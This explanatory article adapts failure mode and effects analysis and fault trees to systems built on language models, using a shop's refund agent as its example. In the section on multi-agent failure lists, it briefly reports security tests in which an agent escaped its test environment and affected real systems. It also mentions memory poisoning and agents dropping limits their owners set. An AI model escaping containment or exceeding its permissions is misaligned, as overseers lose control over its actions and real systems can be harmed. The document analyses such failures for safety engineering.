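# Failure mode analysis and fault trees for systems built around language models

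## What the two methods do and what they assume about a component

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis are methods for working out in advance how a system could fail. Engineers use them on nuclear plants, aircraft, cars and chemical plants. In an FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, such as a reactor losing its cooling water, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it.

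Engineers developed both methods for parts such as pumps, valves and relays, which fail in a few familiar ways at measured rates. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and companies now build systems in which such a model reads messages, looks things up and takes actions. The model has no agreed list of failure modes and no handbook failure rate. How much of the two methods still applies depends on what an analyst needs to know about a part to use them, which is easiest to see with hardware.

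Histories of FMEA usually begin with US military procedures of the late 1940s. The US Department of Defense later described the method in detail in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A. Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), now lists the standard as withdrawn, but people still borrow its worksheet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance, for instance, uses the standard's column headings in an example about a ballast system.

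Fault trees were first used on a missile launch control system. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates this to 1961; other accounts credit Bell Laboratories and give 1962. The first large application was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, its analysts split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. NASA adopted the method late. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, this discouraged the agency from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident of 1986. In the meantime it relied on FMEA and other methods that did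 not produce a probability.

### FMEA: from the part upwards

An FMEA is a table, and most of the work is filling in its columns. Under the Department of Defense procedure, the analyst first defines the system's purpose, the phases and environments in which it operates, each item's output, and what counts as failure. The analyst then draws block diagrams to show which items depend on which.

The analyst next lists the failure modes, which are the distinct ways a part can fail to do its job. The Department of Defense supplies a set of conditions to check for every item, so that the list does not depend on memory alone. The item may operate too early, fail to operate when it should, work only intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or deliver a degraded one. A final entry covers any other failure condition specific to the system.

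For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect on the item itself, on the next larger assembly, and on the system as a whole. Whether an event counts as a mode, an effect, or a cause depends on which part of the system the analyst is considering. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a fuel valve whose actuator stem corrodes and binds, so that the valve cannot open and no fuel flows. "Valve unable to open" is a failure mode to the engineer responsible for the valve, an effect to the one responsible for the actuator, and a cause to the one responsible for the whole valve assembly.

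The analyst then assigns each mode a severity based on the worst thing that could follow. The 1980 standard has four grades, from catastrophic (a death, or the loss of the aircraft or ship) down to minor (an unscheduled repair). The analyst also records how anyone would notice the failure, what would compensate for it, and what design change would remove or control it. The analyst then ranks the modes by severity and frequency together. Many industrial versions do this with a risk priority number, the product of three scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Analysts use the ranking to decide what to fix, starting with catastrophic and critical modes.

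Throughout the table, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. The exception is a failure that nobody would detect. Because it could remain in the system, the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do on top of it. An FMEA does not cover other combinations of failures.

The table can also include numbers. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through an example with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If any failure of either amplifier brought the system down, the system's failure probability would be 0.002. But in experience with this type of amplifier, 90% of failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier covers, and 5% are short circuits, which stop the whole system. The remaining 5% are spread over 28 rarer modes, all of which the analysts cautiously count as critical. Each amplifier then contributes 0.00005 for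 short circuits and 0.00005 for the rarer modes, so the system's failure probability is 0.0002, a tenth of the first estimate. The reduction comes entirely from knowing the failure modes and their shares, including the combined share of the rarer ones.

### Fault trees: from the accident downwards

A fault tree covers one unwanted event, the top event, which the analyst has to define exactly. Suppose a cooling system works as long as two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours. The top event is then "at least two pumps fail to start or fail to run for 12 hours", because "cooling problem" would be too vague.

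From there the analyst steps backwards, and the steps have to be small. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is not that the water company has shut off the supply. Either something blocks the tap or no water reaches it. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on this short-sightedness because a leap straight to the root cause tends to skip the connections that matter. At each step the analyst writes down the causes that are together necessary and sufficient, and joins them with a gate:

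- An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough to produce the event above it.
- An AND gate means that the event above occurs only if all the inputs occur.

The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further and may assign a probability. The analyst has to judge where to stop. A valve has over a hundred parts, but nobody has good failure data on most of them, so trees usually stop at the valve. They must still go deep enough to show what the components share, such as a power line or a water tank.

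A fault tree should include events in which a component works as designed but at the wrong time. If a bridge operator presses the button at the wrong moment and one leaf of the bridge rises into traffic, the bridge has correctly followed a command. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this a fault but not a failure. If a component's normal operation would pass a fault along, the analyst has to assume that the component operates normally, not that it happens to fail and stop the fault.

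The finished tree yields the minimal cut sets. A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if the remaining events would no longer cause the top event after any one is removed. A minimal cut set with only one event marks a weak point, because that event alone causes the top event.

For probabilities, each gate has its own rule. Jahanian gives the general forms:

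- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, meaning that one occurring does not change the chance of the other, the AND rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B) and the OR rule to 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)). For a whole tree, analysts commonly multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the products. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, but the error rarely matters when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

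### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose a plant needs cooling water, and either of two pumps can deliver enough. Both pumps run on the same power supply. During the period of interest, each pump has a probability of 0.01 of failing by itself, and the power supply has a probability of 0.001 of failing.

A short FMEA of this system looks as follows.

| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Severity | Action |
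|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Delivers no water | No flow from A | None while B runs | Marginal | Alarm and prompt repair |
| Pump B | Delivers no water | No flow from B | None while A runs | Marginal | Alarm and prompt repair |
| Power supply | No output | Both pumps stop | No cooling water | Critical | Add a second supply |

The table identifies the power supply, but it has no row for both pumps failing together. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, uses this case to show how much a severity grade depends on the state of the rest of the system. Losing one of two redundant pumps is marginal, but it is critical if the other pump is already down.

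The top event of the fault tree is that no cooling water arrives when the plant needs it. The immediate cause is that pump A delivers nothing AND pump B delivers nothing. Each pump delivers nothing if it itself fails OR has no power. The power failure therefore appears twice in the tree, once under each pump, though it is a single event.

Multiplying out the combinations gives four cut sets: {pump A, pump B}, {pump A, power}, {power, pump B} and {power}. The middle two drop out because they contain {power}, which is enough alone. Two minimal cut sets remain, {power} and {pump A, pump B}. Their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which add up to 0.0011. The exact figure is 0.0010999.

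Working up the tree gate by gate gives the wrong answer here. Each pump delivers nothing with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.011, and multiplying the two probabilities at the AND gate gives 0.00012, about a ninth of the correct value. The multiplication treats the two branches as independent, but both depend on the same power supply. The result would be correct if each pump had its own supply. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) states the general point that gate-by-gate arithmetic is reliable only when no event feeds more than one branch.

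The owner can also use the result to decide where to spend money. The power supply accounts for about 91% of the total probability. Adding a third pump would reduce the total only from 0.0011 to 0.001001, while halving the chance of a power failure would reduce it to 0.0006.

Stamatelatos and colleagues call it bad practice to build a fault tree by combining several FMEA tables, because an FMEA does not record how its causes relate to one another. They do recommend using an FMEA to check a fault tree, since a cause that is in the table but not in the tree needs an explanation.

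### What the pump calculation took for granted

The arithmetic was short because it relied on four unstated assumptions: the list of failure modes is complete, failure rates are stable, failures are independent except where the tree shows a shared cause, and working and failed states are clearly distinct.

The pumps had one failure mode each, but real pumps also leak, start when they shouldn't, or fail to stop. The analyst can leave out failure modes that cannot contribute to the top event, because a fault tree covers only that event, but must think of them first to rule them out. Vesely and colleagues say that it is impossible to identify every component failure mode for any system of some complexity, and they call exhaustiveness a luxury. They also warn that when a calculated failure probability is as small as 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail in some way the analyst did not consider, and with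 a much higher probability. The working assumption is therefore only that the omitted failure modes add little to the total, or at least that somebody can bound their contribution, as with the 5% of leftover amplifier failures.

The figure of 0.01 typically comes from a failure rate λ that an analyst takes from records of similar pumps. The probability of failure over a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that product is small. A pump that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a probability of about 0.01 of failing during 1,000 hours. In their handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a constant rate as the standard assumption. They say it requires that early testing has removed the defective units and that the remaining units have not begun to wear out. The failures that still occur are caused by chance damage, which is too irregular to predict for any single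 pump but happens at a steady rate across many of them. The handbook also tells the analyst to use records that match the present use in failure mode, specification and operating environment, and it ranks records from actual missions above test data and general reliability handbooks.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that one pump's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Dang and colleagues call independence of the basic events a standard assumption, because they take the gates to capture all the dependencies. The gates do this only if the analyst has included every dependency. This tree includes the power supply but omits the possibility of a bad batch of bearings in both pumps. Such a common-cause failure could make the true probability of both pumps failing far higher than 0.0001.

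Last, a pump in this calculation either works or has failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat two-valued outcomes as intrinsic to fault trees and admit that a valve that opens partway is hard to represent. Engineers handle such cases by setting a threshold. The Department of Defense requires a definition of failure in terms of performance and allowable limits for each output. If the plant needs 80 litres a minute, a pump that delivers 79 has failed. The threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but two engineers with a flow meter will agree on whether a pump meets it.

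### A refund agent

The 1980 standard excludes software from its scope, while the 2002 NASA handbook includes software errors among the faults that a tree may contain. Neither document covers a component like the language model at the centre of the system described below.

An online shop handles refunds with an agent, which is a language model that can take actions through other programs. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's code collects the message, the order record and some standing instructions, and passes them to the model as text. The model returns text that may include a reply to the customer and a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names the payment tool, an order number and an amount. The surrounding code, not the model, reads this line and calls the payment tool unless something stops it.

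Two checks can stop a refund. A coded rule check screens every refund against fixed conditions, which might include that it cannot exceed the price of the order. A person must also approve any refund above $200. A $60 refund therefore goes through only the rule check, while a $450 refund must pass the rule check and then wait for the person's decision.

The *model* here is only the trained network that turns text into text. The *harness* is the code around it, which gives the model its context, tools, permissions and checks. A *barrier* is a check or limit outside the model that can stop a harmful action. This system has two barriers, the rule check and the human approval. The rule check is also part of the harness. The code that fetches the order record is part of the harness but not a barrier, because nothing in it will stop the payment if it fetches the wrong order.

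A line in the standing instructions that forbids refunds above the purchase price takes effect only through the model, so it is not a barrier. The rule check applies the same limit to whatever the model produces. Jackson and colleagues draw a similar outer boundary when they aim risk modelling at the AI system, with its tools, scaffolding and interfaces, rather than at the model alone.

Each customer request, from the first message to a payment or a refusal, is one *demand* on the system. Fault tree analysts already use probabilities per demand for components such as a relief valve, which sits idle until the pressure rises and it must open.

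## How a language model's failures differ from hardware failures

Engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones. A random failure comes from wear or chance damage, as with the pumps, and engineers can measure its rate across many identical parts. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. Suppose the programmer of the shop's rule check forgot about discounts and compared each refund with the order's list price. A customer who paid $40 for a $60 kettle could then get $60 back. Every other customer with a discount could also get back more than they paid, on every copy of the software, until somebody rewrote that line.

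Worn parts and software bugs need different repairs. Installing an identical new pump fixes a failure caused by a worn bearing, but reinstalling the same rule check leaves its bug in place.

A language model does not wear out as hardware does, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same from one request to the next. If it approves a refund that it should have refused, the cause lies in the training, in the text it received or in the way the harness runs it. Its failures are therefore systematic. Yet the same message can get a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next, which resembles a random hardware failure more than a software bug.

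### Khlaaf's case against the hardware methods

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues from this distinction that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits and posted it as a preprint in June 2026.

Hardware analysts rely on measured failure rates. Software engineers have no such rates, because they accept that software fails systematically. Their safety standards still set targets, often as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails when it is needed. But developers try to meet these targets through increasingly strict design and checking methods, not by measuring a failure rate for each component as hardware analysts would for a valve.

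According to Khlaaf, many of the strict methods used for conventional software, such as formal verification, do not carry over to trained models, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software failures as if they were random is infeasible and would fail to uncover the design problems behind them.

Operators need to know which inputs make a system fail, whatever they think of the failure rates. An overall failure rate of 0.6% would not show a shop that its refund agent gives in whenever a customer mentions a lawyer.

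The objection to the numbers is weaker. Khlaaf's proposed replacement also ranks each hazard by severity and probability, and Khlaaf acknowledges that determining those probabilities for AI systems is an open problem, so the difficulty is not unique to FMEA and fault trees. It also doesn't affect the logic of a fault tree. If a wrong refund requires the model to propose it AND the rule check to pass it, both must happen whether the failures are random or systematic.

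### Why a deterministic defect has a probability

In software reliability theory, systematic failures can have a rate even in a deterministic program, because nobody controls which inputs it receives. The faulty rule check overpays only if a customer with a discount asks for the full list price. If one request in 500 is like that, the next request has a 0.002 probability of triggering the defect.

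The *operational profile* is the probability distribution over the kinds of demand that a system receives in use. With it, the probability of failure on demand is a weighted average:

P(failure on demand) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of demands of kind x, and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on a demand of that kind. If x describes the input completely, f(x) is 0 or 1 for a deterministic program but can be anything from 0 to 1 for a language model. The formula is the same for both.

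The probability of failure depends on the profile of requests as much as on the program. If the shop holds a sale and one request in 50 now comes from a customer with a discount who wants the list price, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02 with the same code.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this theory transfers directly to AI agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of demands. Its operating conditions also drift as the software and users around it change.

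These obstacles are serious for a general assistant with web access but smaller for the refund agent, because the shop has logs of what customers ask for and can define a failure as any payment that breaks its refund policy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) accepts the classical approach if every reliability claim comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Khlaaf's own proposal to state the operating conditions an AI system is designed for would supply part of this. For a narrow agent, an operational profile is an approximation that the owner can check against the logs.

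### Three sources of variation in a model

A model's results vary for three reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Source of variation | Example in the refund agent | Test that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and numerical differences on one input | The same message gets a refund on one run and a refusal on the next | Repeat the identical input |
| Differences between inputs and contexts | The agent handles a polite claim correctly and a confusing one wrongly | Run many inputs drawn from the operational profile |
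| Changes of model version, prompt or tools | After an update by the provider, the agent starts to accept late claims | Rerun the whole test after the change |

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and part of this variation is deliberate. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick something other than the most likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output.

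In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

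Rounding can make a language model answer the same request differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order of the additions can change with the size of the batch. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

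After the researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also slowed processing. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be wrong. If the shop ran its agent this way and the model wrongly approved a certain message, it would approve that exact message every time. With this fix, an input that had failed occasionally would fail either every time or never.

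A language model can fail because of differences between inputs that look trivial. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning, using typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Across 15 agents, accuracy on the rewritten tasks was between 76% and 96% of the original accuracy, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores. The researchers also gave each of the agents' calls a 20% chance of a technical fault, such as a timeout. Rewording reduced every agent's accuracy more than these faults did, although many of the faults cleared on a retry.

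The third source, a change of version, prompt or tools, has no close counterpart in a pump that stays in service. Pan and colleagues say that evidence from one configuration may not hold for the next, so any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for retesting the affected parts. For the analyst, a new model version is more like a pump of a new design than a replacement from the same factory.

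Testing one input repeatedly therefore measures only the first source. A thousand correct answers to one customer's message show that the agent handles that message reliably, but they are little evidence that it will handle the next customer's message correctly.

When an agent takes several steps, differences between runs on the same input are not fully separate from differences between inputs. *GraphACM* (2026), a method for comparing repeated runs, points out that once two runs diverge, their later actions no longer take place under the same conditions. If the refund agent looks up the order history on one run but not the other, the model receives different input when it decides on the payment.

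### How consistent agents are from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it.

Their score for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1. A split of four to one scores 0.36, and three to two scores 0.04. The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87. (An early version of the paper gave lower figures, because an error in the formula set every task with mixed results to zero.)

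With five runs per task, an average consistency score of 0.87 means that between 80% and 86% of the tasks came out the same way every time. An average of 0.55 means that between 30% and 53% did. Consistent failures also raise the score, so the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, still scored 0.80.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the solutions. They used two harnesses and two temperature settings with each model, and ran each combination ten times. Overall scores from two runs of the same combination could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and in one harness it cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

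The same data show how much of the failure is repeatable. With the other harness and at its normal temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. Two extreme cases bracket what could lie behind that figure:

- If every task had the same 34.4% chance on every run, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and only 0.5% all five times.
- If each task always came out the same way, both figures would be 34.4%.

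The agent succeeded at least once in five attempts on 52.9% of tasks and all five times on 15.5%. It therefore failed every time on about 47% of tasks, and its results varied on the remaining 37%. Most tasks behaved as if a systematic defect were either present or absent, but a large minority behaved as if the outcome were random, with a chance of success that was not necessarily 50%.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one model failed consistently and another's score varied. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, while Qwen reached 0.80 on its best run but did not repeat it. A single run would not have shown whether either model's score was repeatable.

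Agents also vary in how they reach a result. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each. The tools were simulated and always returned the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, the values the agent passes to a tool. Argument similarity was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others.

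Yagubyan found that agents that varied their choice of tools failed more often, while variation in the arguments made no significant difference to success. The second finding should not reassure the shop, because many of the arguments in the study were search phrases, date formats and message texts, which can differ without harm. The refund agent's arguments are an order number and an amount of money, and a change in either could produce a wrong refund.

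### One model with two failure rates

Suppose the shop has tested its model and found that it fails on 0.1% of routine messages and on 10% of disputed ones, in which the customer and the shop disagree about what happened. In a normal month, 5% of messages are disputed. The overall failure rate is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00595, or about 0.6%.

Then a bad batch of kettles goes out, and 30% of messages are disputed:

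0.70 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0307, or about 3.1%.

The rate has risen fivefold with the same model, prompt and tools. Someone watching only the total might blame the provider for a bad model update.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same effect in medicine. Training tends to keep the overall error rate low by allowing more errors on rare cases. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas. The National Academies recommend measuring error rates separately for each scenario.

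For the shop, that means recording the 0.1% failure rate for routine messages and the 10% rate for disputed ones separately. If disputes level off at 15% of messages, the owner can calculate a new overall rate of about 1.6% without testing the model again. The separate rates also show where improvements would help most. Even in a normal month, disputed messages cause 84% of the failures, so halving their failure rate would prevent more failures than eliminating every failure on routine messages.

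The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each group stays constant, but it may change. Disputes about a dangerous kettle may be harder for the model than the disputes in the test, in which case the 10% is also out of date. The analyst can split the disputes into smaller groups, but each group will then have fewer test results. Customers can also change the profile on purpose. If they learn that a certain phrase produces a refund, messages containing it will become common because the agent fails on them.

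### What "no stable failure rate" means

A language model has no failure rate of its own that an analyst could look up in a handbook. The analyst also can't copy the rate from another company's system or a benchmark, or keep using the old rate after an update without checking it. Hardware failure rates also depend on the environment, and NASA's fault tree handbook tells analysts to use failure records from a matching one. But in the refund example, the mix of messages alone changed the rate by a factor of five.

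A language model has a definite probability of failure on demand once the owner fixes the model version, settings, prompt and tools, and states the operational profile. Estimates from tests may be poor, but in principle an analyst can write the probability beside a basic event in a fault tree, as long as the conditions are listed there too.

The number also has to be used differently from a pump's failure rate, which goes into the formula 1 − e^(−λt) to give the chance of failure within t hours of operation. A model left idle overnight gets no closer to failing, because its chance of failure depends on how many demands arrive and of what kind. If the probability of failure on demand is p and the demands are independent draws from the profile, the chance of at least one failure in n demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 messages, that is about 45% in the shop's normal month and 96% after the bad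 batch. These figures are rough, because messages from fifty customers with the same broken kettle are not independent.

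## Writing failure modes for a component that can output anything

An analyst has to define a failure before estimating its probability. The failure-mode column of an FMEA is short for a pump, because a pump can fail to deliver water in only a limited number of ways. A language model can produce any text, so the analyst has to group wrong outputs into categories instead of listing each one.

Published work sorts failure modes by what went wrong in recorded runs, by how an output can deviate from the correct one, by whether a harmful output was accurate, or by which step of the model's development went wrong. The choice of sorting method determines what the finished table can be used for.

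### Lists drawn from recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles pass messages to one another. One might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. The researchers read 150 logs from such systems, named the recurring faults, and refined the definitions until different annotators labelled the faults the same way. They called the resulting list of 14 failure modes MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They then used a language model to apply it to a larger collection of 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks.

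| Category | Failure modes and their shares of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
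| Task verification | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures, not how often a system fails. An analyst can't use 15.7% as the probability of the basic event "agent repeats a step", because the figure is not a share of runs or demands.

The human annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and the language model agreed with them at 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when faults are rare, because two people who each flag 10% of the logs at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly logs that neither flagged, but their kappa will be 0.

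High agreement shows that people apply the definitions similarly, but the list may still be incomplete, and Cemri and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The modes may also overlap. "Loss of conversation history" and "conversation reset" belong to different categories, yet they tend to occur in the same logs, with a correlation of 0.63, and in both cases the agent seems to start over.

MAST counts a run as a failure if the system misses the goal of its task. By that definition the refund agent succeeds whenever it pays the right amount, even if its reply contains another customer's address. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) scores results and conduct separately, because an agent can deliver correct work while leaking confidential data.

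Researchers studied agents that act for different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent dealing with a seller's agent, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. They listed 20 failure modes. In one, an agent passes on a task but drops a limit that its owner had set, such as a maximum price. In another, a final report describes a document as missing although an agent that nobody contacted has it. This list and MAST each include modes that the other lacks, because they are based on different systems. For example, when all the agents share one set of files, a document is less likely to be available only to an agent that nobody contacts.

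A MAST mode can also occur in a run that succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST list to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. The table gives the paper's reported share of runs with "incorrect verification".

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

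An analyst who copies "incorrect verification" into the failure-mode column has recorded a symptom, like a noisy bearing in a pump. The symptom often accompanies failure, but the analyst still has to work out when it leads to a wrong refund.

### One incident under several lists

Pan and colleagues start from reliability engineering instead of logs. Their AI-FMEA has 12 rows, each with typical causes, detection signals and controls. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous operating procedures, excess permissions and a mistaken target. One signal is an attempt to delete something, and the controls include minimal permissions and an independent gate in front of each action. The shop would have to add columns for effects and scores, which the table leaves out and which depend on the system.

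Each row also carries one or more of four levels:

- **Level 1:** a technical component, such as the model or a data source, gives a wrong result.
- **Level 2:** the agent's working loop goes wrong, for example when it picks the wrong tool or retries without end.
- **Level 3:** the agent's conduct breaks a limit on authorisation, privacy or safety.
- **Level 4:** the network of agents fails, or the organisation's oversight of it does.

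A single incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of security tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), continued past the boundary (level 2), affected real systems (level 3) and exposed weak oversight of the test (level 4).

The rows also overlap. Suppose the shop starts to sell a new brand, the model invents a two-year warranty for it, and the agent pays a refund under that warranty. The incident fits "distribution drift" (the cause), "hallucination" (the failure mode) and "unsafe actions" (the effect). An analyst who gave all three AI-FMEA rows a probability and added them up would count this refund three times. The labels for NASA's fuel valve overlapped in the same way, but each engineer there was responsible for a single part.

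Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider only groups of agents that one organisation controls. Writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, they name six failure modes:

- Errors spread from one agent to the next.
- Agents misunderstand each other or lose information in their messages.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
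- Agents conform to each other's mistakes instead of judging independently.
- An agent works from wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants.
- Agents pursue separate goals that produce a poor joint result.

They define a failure mode as the mechanism by which a system fails. Severity is outside their scope, because it depends on the deployment.

To see how far the lists differ, suppose the shop splits its refund agent into a lookup agent that reads the order and a payment agent that requests the refund. A customer paid $40 for a kettle with a list price of $60. The lookup agent's message mentions only the $60, and the payment agent requests a $60 refund without opening the order.

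| List | Where this incident would go |
|---|---|
| MAST | "Information withholding" for the lookup agent and "no or incomplete verification" for the payment agent |
| AI-FMEA | "Multi-agent information loss", or "hallucination" if the order record never contained the figure of $60 |
| Reid and colleagues | "Inter-agent communication failures", or "cascading reliability failures" if the emphasis is on the spread of the error |
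| Shekkizhar and colleagues | "No re-check", because the payment agent relied on a claim it could have tested |

All of these labels are defensible, but they suggest different repairs, such as changing the lookup agent's message format for "information withholding" or adding a lookup before payment for "no re-check".

The same mismatch appears in published work. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, maps its own failure types to MAST. Hallucination falls under three MAST modes: conversation reset, task derailment, and a mismatch between reasoning and action. Memory poisoning, in which false entries get into an agent's stored notes, also falls under three modes, two of which it shares with hallucination. AI-FMEA gives hallucination and memory poisoning separate rows with different controls. So a team that counts its task derailments still doesn't know whether to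 check the model's sources or filter what goes into the agent's memory.

Some failures fit no mode well. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, agents that had to reach a consensus anchored on a midpoint, and this failure did not fit cleanly into any single MAST mode. It seems closer to the conformity mode that Reid and colleagues describe.

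Lists of this kind are a good source of test cases and can fill the cause column of an FMEA. They are a poor basis for arithmetic, which requires failure modes that don't overlap.

### Guide words at the payment call

Chemical engineers faced a similar problem, since the list of possible mishaps with pipes and tanks is also open-ended. Their method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each flow in the plant. The checklist in the US military's FMEA procedure works much like these guide words, with entries such as operating too early or failing to stop. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, describes a recent trend of applying HAZOP-style analysis to systems with machine-learning components.

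For the refund agent, analysts can best apply guide words to the payment tool call, which has a fixed format with an order number and an amount, and is the only way money can leave the shop. Guide words are of little use inside the model, because no analyst can say what each of its many weights is supposed to produce.

The analyst first has to define a correct call. Suppose the shop's policy is to pay once for each valid claim, for the right order and the right amount, after the customer has sent a photo of the damage. Six guide words then give these rows:

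| Guide word | Failure mode | Effect | What the two barriers do | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | No call, although the shop owes a refund | The customer gets no money | Nothing, because they can only stop payments | Compare accepted claims with payments every day |
| Unrequested | A call without a valid claim | The shop pays money it does not owe | The rule check passes any amount up to the order's price | Require the number of an open claim |
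| Repeated | A second call for a refund already paid | The customer gets the money twice | The rule check passes each call separately | Limit the total refunded per order |
| Wrong amount | The amount differs from what the shop owes | The customer gets too much or too little | The rule check stops only amounts above the price | Have the harness calculate the amount |
| Wrong order | The call names a different order | A stranger may get the money | The rule check uses the wrong order's price | Accept only orders from the customer's own account |
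| Too early | The call comes before the photo | The shop may pay a false claim | Nothing, unless the rule check looks for a photo | Block payment until a photo is on file |

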